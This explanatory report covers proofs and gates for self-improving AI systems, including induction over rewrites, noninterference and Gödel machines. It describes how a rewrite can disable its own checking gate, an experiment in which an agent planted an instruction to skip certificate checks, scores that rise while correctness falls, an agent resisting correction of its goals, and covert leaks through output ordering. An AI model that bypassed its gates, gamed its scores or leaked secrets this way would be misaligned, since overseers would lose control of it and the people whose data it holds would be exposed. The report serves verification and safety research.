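# Provable guarantees for self-improving AI: specifications, verified code evolution and mathematically defined interfaces

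## Self-improving software and what it means to prove something about a program

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system produces a better version of itself, which then does the same. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber later described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that parts of this loop are now ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own answers, train on data they generated themselves, and edit the code that surrounds them.

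This makes it hard to get assurances about such a system. Engineers usually learn what a program does by testing it, but the results are for the version they tested and may not hold once the system changes its own code or designs its replacement. A mathematical proof can do more than a test because it can cover every input a program could receive. It is harder to determine whether proofs can also cover every later version of a program that keeps changing, and that question draws on logic and computer science at least as much as on AI.

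Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary in strictness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which the system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for further improvement. An agent that edits its own instructions and works from the edited version already meets that definition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the bottom is plain self-modification, which need not improve anything (some computer viruses rewrite themselves only to avoid detection). Above it is improvement within a fixed method,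 with diminishing returns, and at the top is improvement of the ability to improve. According to the same paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the top.

A change that doesn't improve a system can still destroy a property that people relied on, so such changes matter as much to proofs as improvements do. In this section, a rewrite is one proposed change to the system, good or bad, and the successor is the system after a rewrite takes effect.

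### What a rewrite can change

An AI agent consists of parts of very different kinds, and some are far easier to reason about than others.

The easiest part to change is the code around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. Chen and colleagues include in it the standing instructions, tool definitions, memory stores, the code that decides what runs when, and the rules for stopping. All of it is text that a person or a program, including the agent itself, can read and edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and judges the results by test scores, works at this level. Such changes can be substantial. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes in its mathematical argument that a rewritten scaffold can widen the range of programs an agent is able to produce while the model inside stays the same. The paper does not measure this, but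 it seems right to warn that an unchanged model is poor evidence that the system as a whole has stopped changing.

A system can also alter its model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. It can do this by generating training data, or by scoring its own attempts, and then training on the result. Nobody can identify the weights responsible for a given behavior the way a programmer can point to a line of code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the field into updates to the model and updates to the scaffolding.

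That division leaves out the tools that build and run both: the training code, the compilers, the low-level routines that do arithmetic on the chips, and the programs that decide whether a new version is good enough to keep. Models already rewrite some of these. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get to fourfold. (The company warns that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training.)

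A change to the tools can affect every other part of the system. An error in the training code can end up in the weights, and an error in a compiler can end up in any program it translates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) includes evaluators and update procedures in its list of what a self-improving system may modify, so the system may rewrite the evaluators that judge its rewrites. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded.

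### How far AI companies had automated their own research by late 2026

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. People still chose most of the research directions.

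METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds the tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

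The existence of a speedup is more certain than its size, because none of the published figures shows a slowdown. Lorica puts the speedup at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and at 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

The pace matters here mainly because people have to keep up with it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as models produce more code. If that continues, programs will have to decide more often which rewrites to accept, and it will be important to know what one program can establish about another.

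### What a proof covers that a test does not

A formal specification is a statement in a logical language of what a program must do or must never do. Take a program of three lines that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
if a > b:
    return a
return b
```

Write m for the number it returns. The specification is that, for every a and every b,

m ≥ a, and m ≥ b, and (m = a or m = b).

The last part is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can hold would satisfy the specification.

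A tester would try some pairs, such as (3, 5), (5, 3) and (4, 4), and compare the answers with the correct ones, but could not try every pair. If each number occupies 64 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 10²² years.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a > b. Then the program returns a, so m = a. This gives m ≥ a, and m ≥ b because a > b. The last part of the specification also holds because m = a. Now suppose that a > b is false. Then b ≥ a and the program returns b, so the specification holds for the same reasons with a and b exchanged. Every pair of numbers falls into one of these two cases, so the proof covers all 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs without testing any of them.

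Now suppose that someone, or some AI system, proposes a rewrite:

```
d = a - b
if d > 0: return a
return b
```

The two programs are equivalent in school arithmetic, where a − b is positive exactly when a is greater than b, but they differ on a machine with 32-bit numbers. The largest such number is 2,147,483,647, and on typical hardware a result beyond it wraps around to the negative end of the range. If a is 2,000,000,000 and b is −2,000,000,000, the true difference is four billion, but the machine stores −294,967,296, so the program that computes a − b returns b, the smaller number. That program would pass every test whose inputs lie between minus one billion and one billion. Random tests over the full range would find this fault almost at once, because about a quarter of all pairs trigger it, but other faults appear on only one input in a trillion, or only on inputs that an attacker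 constructs.

An attempt to prove the rewrite correct fails at the step from "d is positive" to "a is greater than b", because that step is not valid in 32-bit arithmetic. The attempt fails there only if it models the machine's arithmetic accurately. If it uses the unlimited whole numbers of school arithmetic instead, the proof succeeds, but the program on the chip is still wrong. A proof is always about a mathematical description of a program, so it is a reliable guide to the program itself only if that description is accurate.

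People also make mistakes in proofs, and a proof about a large program can run to many thousands of steps that nobody wants to read. The remedy is a proof checker, a small program that mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof follows the rules. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity or a lot of computing, but checking a finished one is routine. This asymmetry is the main reason proofs look attractive for self-improving systems. The result of the check depends only on the steps, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or an untrusted AI system. A system that proposes a rewrite could be required to supply the proof with it.

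A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor executes, and it often rearranges the code to make it faster. The proof above covers only the three lines as written, so if the compiler mistranslates them, the machine gives wrong answers even though the proof is valid. A verified compiler prevents this because it has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as its input does. Compilers have also long built their own successors, since many are written in the language they translate and the old version has to compile the new one.

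### Gates, and a thousand rewrites in a row

In this report, a gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite. It may be a person reading the code, a test suite, a second AI model, or a proof checker. For a property people want the system to keep, a gate is sound if it never accepts a rewrite that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects every change is sound, but the system can never improve, while one that accepts every change is complete but gives no protection. With the three-line program, a gate that ran only the small-number tests would not be sound, because it would accept the faulty subtraction. A gate that accepted only the original text, character for character, would be sound but not complete, because it would reject a harmless rewrite that replaced "a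 > b" with "a >= b", which returns the same number in every case.

The gates that AI companies use in practice are mostly not sound. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to the codebase before it merges. When the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have gone through. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and call learned or prompted evaluators "judges". They also observe that self-improvement has worked best where the evaluator is strongest, and they rank formal verifiers highest and a model's unaided self-assessment lowest.

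A small chance of a mistake by the gate may be tolerable for one rewrite, but it is much less so over a long series. Suppose each accepted rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the property, and a lost property never comes back. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the system still has the property is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A sound gate avoids this decay. Suppose the property is that the system never writes to a file outside its own folder, and version 0 has it. If the gate is sound, version 1 has the property because the gate accepted it, and so does every later version. Mathematicians call this reasoning induction. A property that holds at the start and that every accepted rewrite preserves is an invariant, and it holds after any number of rewrites.

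The argument assumes that the gate guarding version 999 is as sound as the one guarding version 0. That is reasonable if the gate stays outside the system, where no rewrite can change it. But the gate is also software, and a self-improving system might speed it up or replace it. If rewrite 400 installs a new gate, the soundness of the old one does not directly guarantee anything about rewrite 401. Someone, possibly the system itself, would have to show that the new gate is sound too. It is also far from obvious that the properties people care about most can be written down as exactly as a rule about files and folders. These problems raise the question of what is needed, beyond a proof that version 0 has some property, to know that version 1,000 has it.

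## Which properties could be guaranteed, and what a specification can leave out

For example, a controller might have to keep a water pump from ever exceeding 10 liters a minute. Its software reads a requested rate, returns the rate at which the pump should run, and may rewrite its own control routine. Proving that the thousandth version is still acceptable requires a definition of "acceptable", and there are at least four candidates. Here, p is the current version and q is the proposed successor.

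The simplest candidate is a safety invariant, a condition that each version must meet on its own. For the pump, the condition is that the returned rate is at most 10 for every request. The system may change everything else, which leaves plenty of room to improve but also lets it become useless, because a controller that always returns 0 meets the condition.

Unchanged input-output behavior is a much stricter property. It requires q(x) = p(x) for every input x, so anything true of the old answers is true of the new ones. This suits rewrites that only make code faster or smaller, but it also preserves mistakes. If version 0 returns 3 when someone requests 4, every later version will too.

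Another option is to require each rewrite to score higher than the version it replaces. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) defines a program q as a strict improvement on p if J(q) > J(p), where J is the score. Version 1,000 must then outscore version 0, but it may be worse in every respect that J leaves out. If J is the number of liters delivered per day, deleting the pump's limit counts as an improvement. The choice of score can also limit the number of rewrites. If J is the number of right answers on a 100-question test, the gate can accept at most 100. No automatic procedure can decide in general whether one program improves on another.

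There is already some evidence that scores mislead in this way. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the score used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside standard fell. It also describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters contaminated the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the modifying agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A sound gate for the invariant "the agent never skips certificate checks" would have rejected that rewrite regardless of its effect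 on the score.

The last candidate is goal preservation, meaning that the successor pursues the same goal as its predecessor. Unlike a requirement of identical answers, it permits new behavior, and it covers the system's purpose, which a safety invariant does not. Specifying it requires a mathematical definition of a goal.

### The induction over rewrites

Let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be the versions in order, and let P be a property. To show that every version has P, it is enough to prove two statements:

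1. P(v₀).
2. For every n, if P(vₙ) holds and vₙ installs vₙ₊₁, then P(vₙ₊₁) holds.

This is the induction that a sound gate makes possible, and it works equally well for a verified compiler that repeatedly compiles itself.

Statement 2 has to be certain. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that wrongly accepts a dangerous rewrite with probability δₙ at step n. For an endless series of rewrites, the paper requires that these probabilities have a finite sum and that the rate at which the gate accepts useful rewrites does not fall to zero. Any constant error rate above zero fails the first requirement, and a gate that keeps getting stricter to meet it may fail the second.

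Even with a perfect proof checker, it is easy to choose a P for which statement 2 is false. Suppose version 0 of the pump software looks like this:

```
control(request):
    return min(request, 10)

update(new, proof):
    if check(proof, "new.control never returns more than 10"):
        install(new)
```

Let R be the property that the current control routine never returns more than 10. Version 0 has R. Someone proposes a rewrite that leaves `control` alone and replaces `update` with a routine that installs whatever it receives. Since `control` has not changed, it is easy to prove that version 1 also has R, and the gate accepts the rewrite. The next rewrite replaces `control` with a routine that returns the request unaltered, and the new `update` installs it without checking it. When someone requests 50, the pump runs at 50 liters a minute.

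The original gate worked correctly. It accepted one rewrite, and the result, version 1, had R, the property the gate was meant to protect. But R concerns only the control routine, so we can't infer anything from it about what version 1 will install.

The remedy is a stronger property, K, which also covers the updating mechanism. A version has K if:

- its control routine never returns more than 10;
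- its update routine is identical, character for character, to the original one, which now demands a proof of K;
- no other part of the program can write to the memory that holds the program.

Suppose vₙ has K. Only the update routine can write to program memory, so only it can install a new version. It is still the original routine, so it installs a version only with a proof that the version has K. If the proof checker is correct, vₙ₊₁ has K. Statement 2 is now true, and since the rate limit is part of K, the limit holds in every version. In mathematics, an induction often fails on the statement people care about but succeeds on a stronger one.

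People are most likely to forget the condition about program memory. If an overlong request could spill into the memory that holds the program, it could replace the control routine without passing through the gate. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) deals with this for a larger system, Antaḥkaraṇa, which is a platform for running AI agents. Its developers added capabilities over six releases, starting with the ability to reconstruct past decisions and ending with a loop in which the system modifies itself. At each release they reran the checks on the original safety invariants and recorded whether these still held unchanged. For the last release they also had a machine-checked proof that nothing could bypass the controls. Rerunning the checks is useful, but by itself it establishes the invariants only for those six releases. To cover a seventh in advance, they would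 need something like statement 2.

K prevents the updating mechanism from ever improving. If someone invents a proof checker that is 100 times as fast, the pump cannot adopt it. A more permissive rule would accept any new update routine that itself installs only safe versions. To apply this rule, the old version would have to establish that the new version's proofs are trustworthy, and systems that reason about their own successors face a logical difficulty in doing this.

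Another approach is to put the gate outside the program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* includes a result that if permitted changes can eventually reach every region of a program's source, no region can hold an unconditional safety rule, because some permitted series of changes rewrites it. That includes the code that evaluates changes. Unconditional protection then requires a boundary the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware. K does not conflict with this result, because it prevents changes from reaching every region. But K holds only if the proof covers every way of writing to memory, and it is often easier to be sure of an external boundary. For the pump, that boundary could be a mechanical valve that passes at most 10 liters a minute.

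One could object that the rate limit was adequate and only its wording was wrong. The essay *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* supports this view. Its example is an internet service that adds positive numbers and whose specification requires only that every output be positive. An attacker who could install arbitrary code could make the service return zero, which would violate the specification. So a proof that the service always meets its specification also proves that no such takeover is possible, although the specification doesn't mention attackers.

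The same applies to the pump if the specification covers every rate the system ever sends to the motor, including after rewrites, and not just those from the current control routine. The two-step failure above would violate that specification, so no valid proof could show that the faulty design meets it. This seems the better way to state the requirement, because nobody has to list the ways an update could go wrong. Whoever writes the proof will still need something like K to complete the induction. The argument also excludes only takeovers that would let an attacker break the specification. An attacker who could only turn the pump down to zero would not violate a limit of 10.

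### Agents that keep their own goals

The gate described so far accepts or rejects rewrites using a rule that people supplied. An agent that understands the consequences of changing itself might also refuse harmful changes because they would frustrate its goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be reached if future versions of the system also pursue it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave a mathematical version of this argument. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved a stronger version and showed when the argument fails.

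In their model, an agent takes an action and receives an observation at each step t. A policy π is a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far, and a utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over the future, multiplying by a discount factor γ, less than 1, for each step of delay. To include self-modification, Everitt and colleagues make each action specify both what the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. In a variant, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy. They deliberately exaggerate what real systems can do by letting the agent make any such change at any time, because if an agent with unlimited power over itself makes no harmful changes, limiting its options will not create any.

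Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it values the future:

| Agent | Utility function for judging the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Switches to a utility function that is always 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Has no preference, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will actually have | Continues to act well by the original standard |

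Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. For the hedonistic agent, the total after that command is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest value possible. With γ = 0.9, that is 10. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep playing as it does now even if it modifies itself, so the command makes no difference to its calculation. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would have no reason to play well, and it judges that future by games won, so it doesn't issue the command.

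The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Let Q₁ be the expected value of an action, judged by the original utility function and taking later self-modifications into account. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal, then for every step t and every history h that the agent actually reaches,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Whatever policy the agent has switched to by step t, its choice is as good by the original standard as the original policy's would have been. The proof is by induction over versions. Suppose the policy at step t chooses optimally. If it installed a successor that would act worse after some possible observation, that choice would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so it would not have been optimal. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless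 modifications. Their result is more useful as a safety guarantee because it holds whichever optimal policy the agent follows.

A realistic chess agent will not change its utility function, but the theorem does not rule out that it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The theorem also protects bad goals as much as good ones. If the designers want to correct an error in the original utility function, the agent will resist. Goal preservation is therefore a doubtful thing to guarantee for people who expect to make such errors.

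Perfect optimization is also an unrealistic assumption, and the conclusion depends on it heavily. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced the perfect agent with one whose choices come within ε of the best achievable value. They proved that the expected future value lost through self-modification, measured at step t, can be as large as the smaller of

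ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most an agent can lose is 10. The bound is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, so the agent may have lost everything. The bound grows because of discounting. A loss of size δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so a disaster far enough in the future counts as at most 0.01.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model also leaves out people who might notice and step in. Errors in what the agent believes or values do not compound in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the corresponding bound is 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and it does not grow with time. Errors from imperfect optimization can compound, and every practical system optimizes imperfectly. Requiring each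 successor to act almost as well as possible is therefore too weak to guarantee near-optimal behavior over a long series of rewrites.

### An email server that meets its specification and leaks

An invariant can hold in every version and still be the wrong one. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on verified compilers, illustrates this with a company's email server. When an employee requests a list of messages, the server must return each of their messages exactly once. The specification allows any order, because the server may be faster if it returns them in the order the disk stores them.

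Suppose the employee has ten messages. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to order them, so the server can convey almost 22 bits, or two or three characters of text, by choosing an order. Over repeated requests, it could spell out the contents of the boss's inbox. Every list would still contain the right messages, and a proof that the server meets its specification would still be valid. The leak could also be accidental. If a rewrite stores everyone's mail in one shared table to save space, a new message to the boss might change the order in which the employee's own messages appear.

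A specification that excludes this must compare what the employee would see in different situations. The standard condition is noninterference, which comes from work at the research institute SRI. One user does not interfere with another if nothing the first user does can influence what the other later sees. For the server, let a stand for everything the employee may know, let s stand for everything secret, such as the boss's mail, and let O(a, s) be what the employee observes. A server that always gives the same answer in the same situation has noninterference if

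O(a, s) = O(a, s′) for every a, s and s′.

If we change the secrets in any way at all, the employee sees no difference.

This condition can fail to prevent leaks when a specification leaves choices open. Suppose O(a, s) is now the set of all lists that the server is allowed to return. If the specification allows any order, that set contains every ordering of the employee's messages, whatever is in the boss's inbox, so the two sides of the equation are equal and the specification passes. Now suppose a rewritten server uses one order when the boss's inbox contains the word "layoffs" and a different order when it does not. The old specification allows both orders, so the new server still satisfies it, but the order reveals whether the boss's inbox contains that word.

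Refinement, the step from a loose description to a more definite program, can turn a secure system into an insecure one, as Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* puts it. In Carroll Morgan's example, the traditional rules let a programmer refine "choose v from T" into "set v to h", where v is visible, h is hidden, and both take values from T. The refined program reveals h. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why this can happen. "The rate never exceeds 10" is a condition on single runs of a program, so each run can be checked by itself. Secrecy is a condition on the whole set of runs, because a list of messages reveals a leak only when compared with the list an observer would have seen if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions on sets of runs hyperproperties. Refinement removes runs from the set. The remaining runs still meet any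 condition that every run met before, but the smaller set may no longer meet a condition on the whole set.

A gate that accepts a rewrite whenever the new version does only what the old one could have done will preserve the pump's limit, but it may not preserve secrecy. To guarantee secrecy, the gate would have to require a proof of noninterference for the actual successor, with its choices filled in. The textbook chapter *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the related point that security properties are subtler than safety properties, and that outlawing certain behaviors is not enough to capture them.

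### What the observer can measure

Suppose the server's owners now require that messages appear in order of arrival. The list an employee receives no longer depends on the boss's inbox. But if all users share one search index, a search might take 40 milliseconds when the boss has little mail and 55 when the boss has a lot, and an employee could detect the difference by timing it. The server has noninterference if O is only the list of messages, but not if O also includes the time the list took to arrive.

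The owners could delay every answer so that it takes exactly 60 milliseconds, but the server might still write to different parts of memory at different moments depending on the boss's mail. If the server shares a rented machine with other customers of a data center, a spy among them may be able to detect those writes. Security researchers call such leaks side channels. Each repair adds something to O, and no theorem shows that O is complete, because what an observer can measure is a fact about the physical world.

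Cryptographers have settled on a fairly good list for their own programs. In *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) use a "leakage trace", which records every memory address the program reads or writes and the outcome of every conditional jump, but not the values in memory. A deterministic program is "constant-time" if any two runs with the same public inputs produce identical leakage traces. Despite the name, this definition doesn't mention time. Most hardware features that affect speed, such as caches, respond to addresses and not to the values stored there, so if a program's addresses and jumps don't depend on its secrets, its running time usually won't either. In known exceptions, the processor itself lets values influence timing. The paper's proofs reach down to RISC-V machine code but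 do not cover the chip.

Even a simple program may have to leak something. One example program asks for a username and a password and prints whether the password is right. The first requirement is that the leakage trace depend only on the username, which is public. The program fails this requirement because it takes a different branch when the password matches. It provably meets a weaker requirement, which allows the trace to depend also on whether the attempt equals the stored password. That leak is harmless in a login program, since the program prints the same fact on the screen. In another program, the owner might want to hide that same bit. Logic alone cannot determine whether a leak is acceptable, so a person has to write the exception into the specification.

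### A menu of deterministic behaviors

A specification could avoid the problem of open choices by fixing every detail, including the order of messages and every memory address, but then hardly any rewrite could improve the server. For self-improving systems, Chlipala instead proposes defining a menu of acceptable behaviors, each deterministic, and letting the system pick one.

For the email server, the menu could consist of all functions f that take the employee's own messages and return them in some order. Sorting by date is on the menu, and so is sorting by sender or by length. Sorting according to the boss's mail is not, because f never receives the boss's mail as an input. The requirement is

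there is an f such that, for every a and s, the server returns f(a).

The order of the words is essential. Suppose the specification said instead that for every s there is an f such that the server returns f(a) for every a. Then f could differ for each secret, and the server could sort by date when the boss plans layoffs and by sender otherwise. Conoly and colleagues give the extreme case, in which f ignores its input and returns the secret.

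Their work shows that the idea is practical for a real compiler but easy to get wrong. When a program needs temporary storage, the compiler chooses the memory address, and a good specification leaves that choice open. The address then appears in the program's leakage trace, so it must not depend on secrets. Conoly and colleagues therefore describe the compiler's choice as an unknown but fixed function, which they call an oracle, whose only input is the leakage trace so far. The compiler may use any such function. Since the input contains only what the program has already revealed, the choice cannot reveal anything more.

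In their first attempt, they did not record the oracle's answers in the trace. If a program requested storage twice in a row, with nothing leaking in between, the oracle received the same input both times and had to give the same answer, so they had accidentally specified that two consecutive allocations always have the same address. Recording each answer in the trace solved the problem. Later they formulated two precise, reasonable requirements for a compiler that preserves secrecy and found that the two are not equivalent. One forbids some optimizations that move a memory read ahead of a random choice, while the other permits them but protects only the leakage trace and not, for instance, values that the program prints. They proved that the existing compiler for Bedrock2, a language similar to C, meets both requirements without changes.

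A self-improving system can also leak information through repeated choices, because it picks from the menu again with every rewrite. If the menu offers six harmless ways to sort messages, and the part of the system that writes the rewrites can read the boss's mail, each choice can convey about 2.6 bits. Over 1,000 rewrites, that is about 2,600 bits, or more than 300 characters. The series of versions would leak even though each version by itself would have noninterference. The pump example had the same flaw, since its specification covered the control routine but not the mechanism that replaced it. To prevent the leak, the process that chooses must also be unable to see the secrets, or the system must choose once, before there are any.

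Somebody also has to certify the menu. This is manageable for the email server, because people only need to agree on one formula and a list of which data are secret from whom, without inspecting each function. The list can take some thought, such as deciding whether the length of the boss's inbox is a secret, and Conoly and colleagues stress that the rules about which inputs may influence which choices differ from program to program. Chlipala's more ambitious illustration is a menu in which every item respects human rights but the items differ in how they design future factories. Nobody has a formula for respecting human rights, and even a formula would need a world model, because the condition concerns effects in the physical world.

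The essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* compares writing a specification to making a wish to a genie, who may grant the literal wording with terrible results. It also explains why some mistakes in specifications are less dangerous than they look. Each layer of a large system has its own specification, and these may conflict. An application might rely on getting a safe default value when it reads the 101st item of a 100-item list, while the compiler treats that read as an error after which anything may happen. If one proof covers the application, the compiler and the hardware together, a conflict that matters makes the proof fail, and the engineers find it. The specifications in the middle then don't need to be trusted separately. Only the top specification, which states what people want, and the bottom one, which describes what the system runs on, can be wrong without any proof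 failing.

A menu of acceptable behaviors belongs in the top-level specification, so a proof will not expose an error in it. People can still look for errors by asking what follows from the specification. For example, asking whether two consecutive allocations could have different addresses would have revealed the mistake in the first oracle design. People can also check whether the menu allows behaviors they know to be bad. Like testing, these checks can find mistakes but can't prove that there are none. AI systems could propose many of the questions, but a system that is allowed to add items to its own menu controls its own gate, and K would then have to cover the menu as well.

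## Deciding whether to accept a rewrite: proofs, tests and statistics

The pump's update routine accepts a rewrite only when a proof comes with it. Most self-improving systems that people have built rely on test scores instead, and a few use statistical tests that keep the chance of a mistake below a chosen level. The right method depends on what people want to guarantee and what resources they have for each decision.

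### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs for T steps and receives rewards from its surroundings. Its software, p, consists of an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for provably useful rewrites of p. A rewrite may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher.

At step t, the machine's goal is to maximize the expected total of all rewards still to come,

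u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

given the current state of the machine and its environment. Designers can use another formula, such as the reward in the worst case. To prove anything about u, the searcher needs axioms, and p contains six groups of them:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory;
- which inputs count as rewards, and what actions and computing steps cost;
- what the designers know about how the environment responds;
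- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation;
- what the memory contained at the start, including p itself;
- the utility function u.

A description of p can be part of p, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

The searcher writes a candidate rewrite into a reserved part of memory and builds a proof about it line by line. It can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory currently contains. No invalid step can get into the proof, so checking it is trivial. The search succeeds when the last line is a "target theorem", which has the form

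u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(leave p running at time t₁).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking the theorem and making the switch take time. The machine then hands control to the rewrite.

If p is left running, it goes on searching and might replace the present software with something better later. Suppose a machine with a million steps left earns one unit of reward per request and needs 10 steps for each. The searcher considers a rewrite that needs only 5 steps per request but deletes the searcher to save memory. If installation takes 1,000 steps, switching earns 999,000/5 = 199,800. Suppose the axioms also imply that the searcher, if left alone, would find a 4-step version after 100,000 steps. Waiting earns 10,000 during the search and 899,000/4 = 224,750 after installation, or 234,750 in total. The target theorem is therefore false, and the machine should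 not switch, even though the rewrite would double its speed. A rewrite that doubled the speed but kept the searcher could pass.

Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The left-hand side includes everything the successor will do, including its own rewrites. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, the machine can therefore change its utility function only if the change is good according to its present one.

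"Globally optimal" sounds stronger than it is. The new program need not be the best possible one, and the machine may never find a rewrite at all. The result is also relative to the axioms, utility function and searcher that the designers supplied. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but this is not quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. If they understate how often a robot falls off cliffs, the machine may prove that a fatal rewrite is an improvement. (Whether a machine can trust the proofs of a successor with its own searcher is a further problem in logic.)

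### Why nobody has built one

One obstacle is the time needed to search for a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tries every program that could generate a proof and gives more time to those with a higher prior probability. In phase i, it runs each program w whose prior probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱP(w) steps. A program with probability 1/1,024 therefore gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. If a suitable program needs f steps, the search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps.

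Computer scientists call this an optimal order of growth because the factor 1/P(w) stays the same as the task gets harder, but the factor can be enormous. If there are 64 equally likely instructions, a program of 20 instructions has probability 64⁻²⁰, and 1/P(w) is about 10³⁶. A computer that executed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years for each step of the program it was looking for. The machine could eventually speed up its searcher, but it would have to use the original, slow searcher to find the first speedup.

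A faster searcher would still need axioms to work from. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how developers trained its underlying model, and nobody has axioms that settle which. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that Schmidhuber's formalism can handle uncertainty, but that it is difficult to obtain an adequate model of a complex learning system and then a proof from it.

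Some target theorems should be much easier to prove than others. Schmidhuber points out that a proof only has to establish which utility is higher, not calculate either one. This may be simple if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and requires almost no resources to install. A machine limited to such speedups therefore looks far more feasible than the general design, though requiring a proof will always exclude some real improvements for which no proof exists.

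### Proofs supplied by the proposer

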